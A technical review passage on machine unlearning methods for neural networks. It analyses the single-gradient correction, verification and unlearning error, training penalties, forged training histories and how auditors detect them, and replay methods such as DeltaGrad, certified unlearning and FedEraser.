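- Data augmentation crops or flips each image at random, so the network sees up to $m$ different versions of it. The owner would need a gradient for each, and a way to recreate them.
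- With momentum of 0.9, the multiplier would have to be about ten times as large, except for appearances near the end of training.
- With Adam, no fixed multiple of the example's gradient matches its contribution, which is also a problem for rollback.

During training, ResNet18's batch normalisation layers rescale each image's values using the mean and variance of its whole batch. The gradient of a batch is then not the average of separate gradients for each image, so "the forgotten example's gradient" has no exact meaning.

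The theory behind the method also assumes batches of one. Thudi and colleagues use it to show that a small verification error means something for the whole distribution of possible models, not just for one pair. Let $P''(w)$ be the probability density of the unlearned weights, $P'(w)$ that of the retrained weights, and $v$ the verification error averaged over all orders of the data. Then

$$\lvert P''(w) - P'(w) \rvert \le K v$$

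where $K$ limits how sharply the density of the training noise can change. The proof pairs each order of the data with the same order after striking out the forgotten example. With batches of one, this deletes whole steps and leaves the others alone. With batches of 64, it leaves a batch of 63, in which every other image counts for 1.6% more than before, and the correction takes no account of that.

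The proof treats all training noise as a single random amount added to the final weights, with the same distribution whether or not the example was used in training. It also requires the correction to depend only on the initial weights and the order of the data. The single-gradient correction, as derived, meets this requirement.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The expansion also holds when $w_0$ is a model already trained on other data, in which case $t$ counts only the steps taken since then. This helps because fine-tuning usually takes fewer steps than training from scratch, so the curvature sum has fewer terms. The weights also tend to move less, so a gradient at $w_0$ better approximates the gradients that SGD used.

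Starting from a pretrained model may also reduce the accuracy lost to the restrictions on training. Thudi and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It reached its best accuracy, about 92%, after three epochs, without any of the features they had removed.

The benefit depends on the forgotten example being absent from the earlier training data, because the correction can't remove what the model learned from it before $w_0$. Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest pretraining on a public dataset, but acknowledge that it isn't always possible to find one from which nobody will ask to have data removed.

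### Initial or final weights?

The derivation and the experiments do not use the same formula. In the derivation, the gradient uses the initial weights. But where Thudi and colleagues describe how they measured verification error, they write the correction as

$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(w_t; b_{\text{first}})$$

with the gradient at the final weights $w_t$. (Their notation for the weights is slightly different because they number steps from the start of an earlier phase of training.) This is one step of gradient ascent on the trained network.

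The factor $m$ is also missing, because the protocol removes only the first batch of the run. The comparison model skips that step but trains on all the later batches, which would include the same images again in a run of several epochs. It therefore isn't a model retrained without those images.

The reference to the final weights could be a notation error, since the rest of the paper describes a method that depends only on the initial weights. Thudi and colleagues released the code for their experiments, and the line that computes the gradient would show which weights they used.

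The size of the correction depends heavily on whether it uses the initial or the final gradient. Ordinary training pushes the correct label's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$, so the push shrinks as the network learns. Suppose $p_y$ is 10%, 40%, 60%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 94%, 96%, 98% and 99% at an image's ten appearances. The upward pushes then add up to about 2.5, whereas ten times the initial push is 9 and ten times the final push is 0.1. These figures are for logits, not weights, but they suggest that the initial gradient can remove several times the image's direct contribution, while the final gradient removes almost none of it.

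When a large network fits every training example exactly, and the loss is lowest at an exact fit, the gradient at the trained weights is zero. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that in this case, any method that adjusts the trained weights using loss gradients at those weights does nothing except add whatever random noise it includes. An ordinary classifier only approaches this case, because cross-entropy loss never quite reaches its minimum. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients at the initial weights, where the network hasn't yet fitted anything.

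The final weights are sometimes the better choice. In the one-weight network with a learning rate of 0.5, the version that uses them ends at about 2.1, much closer to the retrained weight of 2.5 than the derived version's $-0.25$. No single weight can fit targets of 2, 10 and 4 together, so the forgotten batch still has a large gradient at the end of training. Which version comes closer to retraining depends partly on how well the network fits the example.

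The final-weights version also loses the theoretical support. Thudi and colleagues explain that their bound doesn't cover rollback because the logged gradients come from intermediate weights. Rounding errors make these weights differ from run to run, even with the same start and the same order of data. The final weights differ for the same reason. With this version, the owner no longer needs the initial weights, which fits the paper's statement that the method requires no storage. But each correction changes the weights at which the next request's gradient is computed, so the order of requests starts to matter.

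One step of ascent at the final weights can have a justification of its own. Melamed and colleagues start from the fact that, after long training, the weights of certain simple networks point in nearly the same direction as a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the suitably scaled weights, $N$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is a label of $1$ or $-1$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the solution relies on example $i$. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's term, and with the right step size it cancels the term. The loss gradient is tiny when the fit is good, so the step size must be correspondingly large. This step size is unrelated to $\eta m / b$.

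*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later merged the two methods. It repeats the expansion around the initial weights for networks in which many weights are fixed at zero, then identifies the resulting correction with gradient ascent, which it defines as adding gradients to the trained model. Its experiments run ascent for five epochs, or about 100 steps for a deleted CIFAR-10 category of 5,000 images in batches of 256. Each step uses a gradient computed at the final trained weights or at weights that ascent has already changed. The paper's error bound is for adding back gradients computed at the initial weights, so it doesn't cover the procedure tested.

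## Predicting the error that remains, and training to reduce it

The single-gradient correction leaves the curvature sum in the weights, so the corrected network still differs from a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues propose a measure of that difference, a way to estimate it without retraining, and a change to the training loss that reduces it.

### Distance from the retrained weights

Verification error is the Euclidean distance between the unlearned weights $w''$ and the retrained weights $w'$:

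$$v = \lVert w'' - w' \rVert_2$$

Thudi and colleagues prefer $v$ to measures based on outputs because matching weights imply matching outputs, but not the reverse. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so on any finite set of inputs the two models' outputs converge as $v$ goes to zero. But swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any output.

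This argument is strongest when $v$ is close to zero, but unlearned networks often have a larger $v$. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared several gradient-based methods for deleting a digit from small MNIST networks. Networks at similar distances from the retrained weights could behave very differently on the deleted digit.

A large distance can also mean little. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that a retrained model was 141.8 from the original model and 141.9 from another retrained model. By that measure, leaving the original untouched would be as good as retraining. According to *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), distances mislead because hidden units can end up in a different order and because training can settle in distant regions of weight space that work equally well.

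Thudi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting both models from the same weights and training them on the same batches in the same order, except for the removed batch. Rounding errors still add to the distance.

Researchers continue to use weight distance. *SUPREME* (2026), an evaluation framework for image unlearning, computes it layer by layer, and *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends such measures mainly on the grounds that they are standard practice. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compare 23 methods using 11 metrics, including weight distance, and conclude that no single metric is enough.

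### What the bound on distributions is worth

The theoretical support for using verification error is the bound $\lvert P''(w) - P'(w) \rvert \le K v$ on the densities of the unlearned and retrained weights, where $v$ is now the verification error averaged over all orders of the data. For each order, the two densities are the same noise curve, shifted by the verification error. If the curve's slope never exceeds $K$, the shift changes the curve's height at any point by at most $K$ times the verification error.

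Even under the proof's assumptions, which include batches of one and a correction that depends only on the initial weights and the order of the data, the bound is weak for a large network. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ weights. Its density peaks at $h = (2\pi s^2)^{-D/2}$, and its steepest slope is $K = h / (s\sqrt{e})$. Two densities that never exceed $h$ can't differ by more than $h$ anyway, so the bound adds something only if $Kv < h$, which means

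$$v < s\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65\,s$$

For the bound to guarantee privacy, the verification error, which combines differences in millions of weights, would have to be about as small as the noise in a single weight. The lowest verification error that Thudi and colleagues report for DistilBERT is 0.43, which would require noise of at least 0.26 in every weight. That is probably several times the size of a typical weight in such a model. The bound is a reason to prefer a smaller $v$, but it is far from a privacy guarantee.

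### An estimate that needs no retraining

Measuring $v$ requires the retrained model, and an owner who has that model doesn't need an approximation. Thudi and colleagues therefore estimate the size of the error that remains after the correction, starting from the $\eta^2$ part of the curvature sum, $\eta^2 \sum_{i} H_i \sum_{j<i} g_j$.

If training moved the weights evenly from $w_0$ to $w_t$, they would have covered a fraction $i/t$ of the way by step $i$. The derivation replaces the inner sum with $i(w_t - w_0)/t$. A Hessian can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, so the next step replaces each $H_i$ with the average of those values over the run, $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$. What remains is the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + (t-1)$, which equals $(t^2-t)/2$. The result is the unlearning error:

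$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2}{t} \cdot \sigma_{\text{avg}} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales how strongly one update can affect another. The second factor is the net distance the weights moved divided by the number of steps. The third measures how sharply the loss curves, and it is zero when the loss is linear, because the gradients then don't depend on earlier updates. The last factor counts the pairs of an earlier and a later step, so $e$ is zero for a run of one step.

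The published formula seems to contain one factor of $\eta$ too many. The weights move by $-\eta$ times the sum of the gradients, so replacing that sum with the movement should have divided by $\eta$, turning $\eta^2$ into $\eta$. In the one-weight network from the earlier sections, with a learning rate of 0.05, the size of the $\eta^2$ part is 0.035. The formula with $\eta$ gives 0.038, and the published one gives 0.0019.

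If the compared runs share a learning rate, the extra factor rescales $e$ without changing their ranking. But the factor also means that $e$ is not a distance in the same units as $v$. For DistilBERT without any penalty, $e$ was 85.10 and $v$ was 4.35.

### A rating for the training run, not the record

No factor in $e$ depends on the forgotten example, so every record in a training run has the same unlearning error, and the owner can compute it before anyone asks for a deletion. The sum from which $e$ is derived has $t(t-1)/2$ terms, and only $t-1$ of them involve an example used once.

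In the one-weight network with a learning rate of 0.05, the correction leaves an error of 0.010 after forgetting the first batch and 0.030 after forgetting the second. The unlearning error is the same in both cases. An owner can use it to choose between training setups, but it doesn't measure how much of a person's record is left.

Measures that do depend on the example exist for simple models. For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, Zhao and colleagues derive how much retraining without an example $x_f$ changes the prediction for any input $x_a$:

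$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big(x_a^\top H_r^{-1} x_f\big)\, r_f$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $H_r$ is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set, including the penalty, and $r_f$ is the original model's prediction for the forgotten example minus its label. When $x_a = x_f$, the term in brackets measures how unusual the example is compared with the retained data. Retraining therefore changes the prediction most for unusual, badly fitted examples. The owner can compute all of this in advance, but for deep networks the calculation relies on approximations that hold only near the retrained weights.

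### Fewer steps and weight decay

Each factor in $e$ suggests a way to make a network easier to correct. Thudi and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and VGG-19, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The simplest option was to train for fewer steps. Over five epochs, $e$ grew almost in proportion to $t$, so stopping earlier reduced it but also lowered accuracy.

They next tried to limit the distance $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert$ with ordinary weight decay, which adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the weights' norm to the loss. The distance can't exceed $\lVert w_t \rVert + \lVert w_0 \rVert$, so they expected smaller final weights to mean less movement. But this bound is very loose, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. A weight that starts at 3 and would have ended at 3.5 may end at 2 instead, so it is smaller but has moved twice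 as far.

Decay had inconsistent effects on $e$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs, $e$ was 161 without decay, 421 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 87 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The network trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ was also slightly more accurate than the one without decay, at 78.0% against 76.6%. For VGG-19, both strengths made $e$ worse, raising it from 109 to 347 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 176 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Thudi and colleagues also tried to reduce the curvature with a penalty based on the output probabilities, but saw no benefit.

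Another option is pruning, which fixes many of a network's weights at zero. Jia and colleagues extend the error bound to pruned networks. Only the remaining weights count towards the movement and the curvature, so the bound shrinks as the network gets sparser. When they deleted CIFAR-10 classes from ResNet-18, the gap between approximate methods and retraining narrowed with sparsity. At 99% sparsity, forgetting improved but accuracy on the other data fell somewhat.

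### The standard-deviation penalty

Thudi and colleagues' own proposal adds a penalty on the spread of the logits:

$$L_{\text{SD}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} (z_i - \mu)^2}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $z_i$ are the $c$ logits for an example, $\mu$ is their mean and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Cross-entropy alone always falls as the gap between the correct logit and the rest grows, so training keeps moving the weights. The penalty counteracts this, so the weights can stop moving.

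With two categories the stopping point has a simple form. Let $a$ be the correct logit's lead over the other one. The standard deviation of the two is $a/2$, so the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-a}) + \frac{\gamma a}{2}$$

The derivative of the loss is zero when the probability of the wrong category is $\gamma/2$. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the loss is lowest when the model is 99.5% confident in the correct category, and with $\gamma$ at 0.1, when it is 95% confident. With $\gamma$ at 1 or above, the loss is lowest when the model gives both categories equal probability.

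For a linear classifier that starts with equal weights for both categories, the smallest change to the weights that produces a lead of $a$ on one example $x$ has length $a / (\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the best lead from about 5.3 to 2.9, which shortens this change by 44%. The penalty also reduced how far the weights moved in the deep networks, and it left the average curvature almost unchanged.

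The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs, with $e$ measured over one further epoch:

| Penalty $\gamma$ | ResNet-18: $e$ | ResNet-18: accuracy | VGG-19: $e$ | VGG-19: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.49 | 77.11% | 141.73 | 77.69% |
| 1 | 101.79 | 74.50% | 123.17 | 76.81% |
| 5 | 98.30 | 73.21% | 113.27 | 77.16% |
| 10 | 90.71 | 69.13% | 107.90 | 74.07% |
| 15 | 86.17 | 68.46% | 78.82 | 65.32% |
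| 20 | 11.50 | 34.74% | 27.94 | 31.18% |

With $\gamma$ at 5, ResNet-18's unlearning error fell by 26% and its accuracy by about four percentage points. VGG-19's error fell by 20%, with a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy. The very low errors in the last row come from networks that had learned little.

The benefit doesn't always last. After 30 epochs, the same penalty lowered VGG-19's error by only 4%, and on CIFAR-100 after 50 epochs, every penalty strength tested gave VGG-19 a higher error than no penalty. Differences this small may be noise. The unlearning error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 after 40 epochs with no penalty was 170 in one set of runs and 210 in another, apparently under the same settings.

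DistilBERT responded much better. Thudi and colleagues measured both errors over a fourth epoch of training on the film reviews. One setting of the penalty reduced verification error from 4.35 to 1.57, while accuracy went from 92.1% to 92.7%. A stronger penalty reduced verification error to 0.57, with accuracy still at 92.1%. With even stronger penalties, accuracy fell to 87% and then 85%, and verification error stopped improving.

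*Ready2Unlearn* (2025) later took up the idea of preparing a model for deletion during training. It argues that general techniques such as weight decay often fall short because they weren't designed for unlearning.

### How well the estimate tracks the distance

Thudi and colleagues compared $e$ with $v$ in 160 setups, varying the architecture, the length of earlier training, the batch size and the strength of the penalty. The correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, so the estimate accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in verification error. When only the penalty varied, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, and 0.998 for DistilBERT. The correlations they report as a single run gets longer, 0.93 and 0.97, are less informative because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate.

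These results support using $e$ to rank setups, but they are weaker evidence about the correction itself. In the formula given for the experiments, the correction is a gradient at the final weights multiplied by $\eta/b$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32, that gradient would need a length of 3,200 to move the weights by one unit, so the correction probably barely changes the measured distance. Thudi and colleagues don't report the uncorrected distance, so it is unclear how much of the lower verification error comes from the correction and how much from training that moves the weights less.

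Across 104 setups, $e$ also correlated with the verification error of rollback, at 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100. The formula for $e$ was derived for one correction but predicts the error of a different one about equally well, which makes sense if both errors mostly reflect how far two training runs diverge after a small change.

### When the weights and the membership score disagree

Graves and colleagues had judged rollback by membership inference, so Thudi and colleagues checked whether that measure correlates with verification error. They trained 27 sets of models, each with an original, a rolled-back and a retrained model. For each set they computed the verification error and the rolled-back model's privacy risk score for the forgotten example, which estimates the probability that the example was in the training data. The correlation between the two was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and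 −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

With so few models, this can't establish that the two measures are unrelated. Even if all 27 sets were used for the CIFAR-10 figure, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1. But if a smaller distance reliably meant a lower score, the correlation would be strongly positive.

The comparison also used the raw score of the rolled-back model. A retrained model's score is not necessarily low, so it would have been fairer to compare the distance between the two models' weights with the difference between their scores.

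Verification error and the privacy risk score do not always change together. On networks trained without the penalty, the single-gradient correction roughly halved the score. A step along an example's own gradient raises the loss on that example faster than any other small step of the same length, so it can change the score substantially while barely changing the distance to the retrained weights. The penalty greatly reduced verification error but had no consistent effect on the score.

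People who claim that a network has forgotten someone's record should therefore specify how they measured it. A low membership score doesn't show that the weights are near those of a retrained model, and an attacker may still succeed even when they are. Thudi and colleagues add that they have no scale for judging how small either error must be, and think the answer depends on what the user wants from unlearning.

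### The same weights without the example

Some of the same researchers raised a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). They argue that closeness to a retrained model can't define unlearning, because training can reach the same weights with or without a given example.

If two people supply identical photographs and one asks for deletion, the model's owner could say that every update made with the deleted photograph could have come from the other copy. Training without the deleted record could then produce the same weights, so under a definition based on weights alone, the owner has unlearned the record without changing the model.

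The argument holds even without exact copies, because SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. An owner who kept a log of the weights and batches at every step could find each batch that held the record and replace it with another batch that gives almost the same update. This replacement, which the paper calls forging, produces a plausible training history that omits the record and ends at the unchanged weights.

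Larger batches make it easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from one example, the chance that a batch of $b$ examples gives an update at least $\epsilon$ away from the mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

As $b$ grows, almost every batch gives nearly the mean update, so one batch can replace another. The researchers tested this with LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, on MNIST. They drew random batches that excluded the chosen image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights after a step differed from the real ones by about $10^{-6}$. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference was still below $10^{-4}$.

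The argument shows that the final weights alone can't prove unlearning, because a person who receives only those weights can't tell whether the owner removed anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a definition of unlearning has to refer to the procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check that the owner followed it. The original network may still hold information about the record, though, and an owner who honestly retrains learns something from the distance to the retrained model.

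Training order causes the reverse problem, in which the same data lead to different weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. Accuracy on a mathematics test after unlearning varied by more than 20% between orders. They also prove, for linear regression, that repeated gradient ascent on the forget set makes two such models diverge exponentially, so they can't both match the same retrained model.

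### Can an auditor detect a forged history?

Later work has mostly questioned whether forging is practical. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every step sampled in the experiments.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked how large an error an auditor should tolerate. Repeating an honest training step gives slightly different weights because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. For LeNet on MNIST with batches of 1,000, they measured differences of about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on a different type. The forged steps in the original experiment had errors of about $10^{-6}$, so an auditor who knew the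 normal range could have caught them.

At standard precision, forging a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times the largest errors that occur without forging. Replacing one image in a large batch sometimes brought the error within a factor of ten of that honest maximum, but not consistently. Forging worked worst when the model's loss on the image was high, as it often is early in training. To hide a record, the model's owner has to replace it every time it appears, including early in training.

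Detection still depends on choosing the right threshold. In one comparison, repeating honest training on a different type of processor changed the result by $10^{-6}$, so an auditor who allowed only $10^{-8}$ would have rejected it. In bfloat16, a lower-precision number format, some forged steps with one replaced example had errors no larger than those of honest steps. Suliman and colleagues also found that infinitely many batches may produce exactly the same gradient, but they suspect that finding one made of valid images and labels is computationally infeasible.

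*The Measure of Deception* (2025) similarly proves that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. But auditors are worried about owners who would engineer the data.

All these checks require a record of training, so they don't make it possible to prove deletion from the final weights alone. They also require the owner to show the auditor the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) avoids revealing the data by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that it did a computation correctly without disclosing the inputs. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. Thudi and colleagues had suggested this kind of verifiable computation, but warned that it isn't enough alone. A proof that the owner trained on certain batches doesn't show why the owner chose them, so an auditor would also need to know where the data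 came from.

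## Replaying training instead of subtracting from it

Neither rollback nor the single-gradient correction accounts for the forgotten examples' effect on later updates. A model owner with a record of training can instead rerun the affected part without those examples, or estimate the result of doing so. The exact rerun is simple but often takes nearly as much computation as retraining.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

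A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. If the owner has one from before the forgotten example first appeared, that checkpoint doesn't depend on the example, and training can continue from there on the retain set. But in a run of ten epochs, every example appears in the first epoch, so the owner has to repeat at least nine epochs.

Even with a single pass through the data, the computation saved by replaying from a checkpoint shrinks quickly as the number of examples to be forgotten grows. X calculates that if $m$ such examples are scattered at random and a checkpoint exists just before the earliest one, the owner must still repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of the run on average, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

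X also tested whether language-model training can be replayed exactly. The replay keeps the original batches, random seeds and learning rates, but replaces each forgotten text with a dummy text that has zero weight in the loss. The loss is summed rather than averaged, so removing a text doesn't rescale the others. With a 2.8-billion-weight model and a random 5% of the training texts deleted, the replay matched a separate run of the same procedure in every bit of the weights and the optimiser state. The starting checkpoint took 11.1 GB and the record of the run only 4.1 MB. But the replay took almost as long as the original run, 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183.

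This exactness requires the same software, the same type of processor and the same number format. X demonstrated it only on single processors. Large models are trained on many processors at once, which makes rounding differences harder to avoid. The experiments also started from pretrained models, so they removed texts only from the later training.

There is also more than one way to train without the forgotten texts. In a 160-million-weight model, X packed the remaining texts into new batches instead of leaving gaps. The final weights were 1.9 to 3.2 away from those of the exact replay, even though both models had trained on the same retained texts.

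Some owners have no checkpoint. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) recovers one by running gradient descent backwards. A step of gradient descent on the full dataset gives $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t)$, so undoing it means solving

$$w_t = w_{t+1} + \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

where the unknown $w_t$ is on both sides. Gradient ascent takes the gradient at $w_{t+1}$ instead and so misses. In the one-weight network from the earlier sections, the last batch (target 4, learning rate 0.5) moved the weight from 5.5 to 4.75. Solving $w = 4.75 + 0.5(w - 4)$ gives 5.5 again, while a step of ascent gives 5.125. If the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the loss, standard optimisation can find the solution.

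The method is fast when the owner rewinds only a few steps. But full-dataset gradient descent uses every example in every step, so a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training still contains most of the forgotten data's influence.

Rezaei and colleagues instead applied standard unlearning methods to an earlier checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter language model, then scaled the resulting weight change and added it to the final model. This usually worked worse than unlearning the final model directly.

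### DeltaGrad

Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, replay every step of training but estimate most of the gradients instead of computing them. Suppose the owner deletes $r$ of $n$ examples. Let $w_t$ be the original weights at step $t$, $\hat w_t$ the replayed ones, and $L$ the average loss over the full dataset. A step of gradient descent on the retain set is

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \frac{\eta}{n-r}\Big[\,n\nabla L(\hat w_t) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \nabla L_i(\hat w_t)\Big]$$

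The sum covers only the forgotten examples, so it is cheap. The full gradient $\nabla L(\hat w_t)$ is expensive, but the owner has stored the full gradient at the nearby weights $w_t$ and can correct it for the difference:

$$\nabla L(\hat w_t) \approx \nabla L(w_t) + B_t\,(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

$B_t$ approximates the Hessian. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique, builds it from a few earlier steps at which the owner knows how much both the weights and the gradients differed. DeltaGrad computes exact gradients at the start and at regular intervals afterwards to keep these differences up to date.

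In the one-weight network, after the batch with target 10 is dropped, the replay reaches the last batch at a weight of 1, where the original run was at 5.5. The gradient stored for that batch is 1.5. The correction adds $1 \times (1 - 5.5) = -4.5$, which gives a corrected gradient of $-3$. Subtracting half of this gradient moves the weight from 1 to 2.5, exactly the retrained value. Rollback keeps the update from the stored gradient and ends at 0.25.

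DeltaGrad stores the weights and the gradient at every step. With plain SGD, the amnesiac log already contains both, since adding up its entries gives the weights and dividing an entry by $-\eta$ gives the gradient. An owner who has kept that log could therefore use it to replay training instead of subtracting updates, provided the training data are still available.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with one minimum), the error shrinks faster than $r/n$, the share of data deleted, whereas an untouched model's error is roughly proportional to $r/n$. For mini-batches of size $B$, the bound has an additional term, $1/B^{1/4}$. This term is 0.35 for batches of 64 and still 0.10 for batches of 10,200, the size used in most of their tests, so the theory guarantees little for ordinary batch sizes.

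DeltaGrad was accurate on simple models. Wu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on four datasets and deleted up to 1% of the examples. The replayed weights were within 0.0001 of the retrained ones, at least ten times closer than the original weights, and DeltaGrad ran 1.6 to 6.5 times as fast as retraining. After 100 separate deletions from MNIST, DeltaGrad's weights were 0.00014 from the retrained ones, compared with 0.0050 for the original weights.

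For a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, DeltaGrad's speed-up was only 1.4 times. The loss is no longer convex, so DeltaGrad computed exact gradients during the first quarter of training, at every second step after that, and wherever the loss was not locally convex. On larger networks, Wu and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which makes the problem convex again but assumes that the forgotten examples were not used to train the frozen layers.

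### A stored vector for each example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, do the replay before anyone asks for a deletion. For each training example $u$, they track the difference $d_t$ between the weights that training without $u$ would have reached and the weights it actually reached. The difference starts at zero and follows

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,d_t + \mathbf{1}[u \in b_t]\,\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(w_t; u)$$

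where $b$ is the batch size, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $b_t$. When the batch contains $u$, the last term cancels its direct contribution. At every step, the first term accounts for how the existing difference changes the next update. The single-gradient correction expands everything around the initial weights, whereas this recursion expands around the weights that training passed through.

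In the one-weight network, removing the batch with target 10 gives a difference of $0.5 \times (1 - 10) = -4.5$. The update on the last batch halves that difference to $-2.25$. Adding this to the final weight of 4.75 gives 2.5, the retrained value. The result is exact only because the loss is quadratic.

The owner stores the final difference vector for every example. To delete one or more examples, the owner adds the sum of their vectors to the weights. This step needs no training data and takes milliseconds.

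The preparation is much less practical for a large network. Each vector takes about one Hessian-vector product per training step. For ResNet18 on 50,000 images, preparing all the vectors would take at least as much computation as tens of thousands of training runs, and the vectors would fill about 2.2 TB. The owner could instead wait for a request and compute a single vector for the whole forget set, but that would still take at least as much computation as retraining and require the weights from every step. The vectors also contain information about the training data. Qiao and colleagues suggest letting each person keep their own vector and hand it over with the deletion request.

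To turn the approximation into a guarantee, they add random noise to the weights, in proportion to a bound on the remaining error. The unlearning is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

$$P(\text{unlearned} \in W) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P(\text{retrained} \in W) + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one with the same noise.

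The error bound contains a factor $\rho$ raised to the number of training steps, where $\rho$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference in the weights. In a strongly convex problem with small steps, $\rho$ is below 1 and the error shrinks. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, as it does in deep networks, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the bound grows with every step.

Qiao and colleagues tested a logistic regression with 7,850 weights and a small convolutional network with 21,840 on MNIST. When they deleted 30% of the data, the predicted change in loss on the forget set correlated with the actual change at 0.96 for the logistic regression and 0.74 for the network. They then deleted 20% of the data one example at a time, which left the network with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.75% after retraining. The deletions took 0.03 seconds in total, but the preparation took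 534 seconds. Judging by the reported speed-up, retraining for the same requests would have taken about 690 seconds, so the overall saving was modest.

For logistic regression, they used $\epsilon = 1$, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. For the network, they used $\epsilon = 100$, which allows a factor of up to about $10^{43}$ and so guarantees essentially nothing.

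### Replaying clients' updates

*Federated Unlearning* (2020) introduced FedEraser, a replay method for federated learning. The server stores the updates from each participant, or client, and corrects them one round at a time when a client leaves:

1. The server discards the departing client's updates and starts again from the initial model.
2. In each replayed round, the remaining clients train briefly on the current corrected model and send back new updates $\hat U_k$.
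3. The server combines each new update with the stored one, $U_k$, by taking the direction of the new and the length of the old: $\tilde U_k = \lVert U_k \rVert\, \hat U_k / \lVert \hat U_k \rVert$.
4. It averages the results, weighted by how many records each client has, and adds the average to the model.

A short training run is enough to find each update's direction, and using the stored length means the clients don't have to repeat the rest of the training. Because the clients compute each direction on the corrected model, the method avoids most of the order problem that rollback leaves unsolved. The stored lengths still come from a run that included the departed client, so some of that client's influence can remain, and FedEraser gives no bound on it. The method also requires the remaining clients to be available and to still have their data.

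*FedRecover* (2022) was designed to repair a model after an attack by malicious clients. It requires less work from clients because the server estimates their updates from the stored history, much as DeltaGrad estimates gradients. According to *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey with the same title as the FedEraser paper, the server requests an exact update when an estimate is suspiciously large.

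### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Researchers in data attribution, who study how a model's output would change if some training examples had been missing, developed much of the same mathematics for a different purpose. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) looked for training examples that make a model worse. They defined an example's SGD-influence as the difference between the final weights with and without it, which is Qiao and colleagues' $d_T$, and estimated the example's effect by retracing the steps of SGD.

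Retracing the steps backwards makes this affordable for many training examples at once. Let $u_T$ be the gradient of the output of interest, such as the loss on one test image, at the final weights. Going back through training, the owner updates it with

$$u_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,u_{t+1}$$

and, at each step, adds $\frac{\eta}{b}\,u_{t+1}^\top \nabla L(w_t; x)$ to the score of every example $x$ in the batch. One backward pass estimates the effect of every training example on one output. Qiao and colleagues' forward recursion gives the effect of one training example on all the weights, and so on every output.

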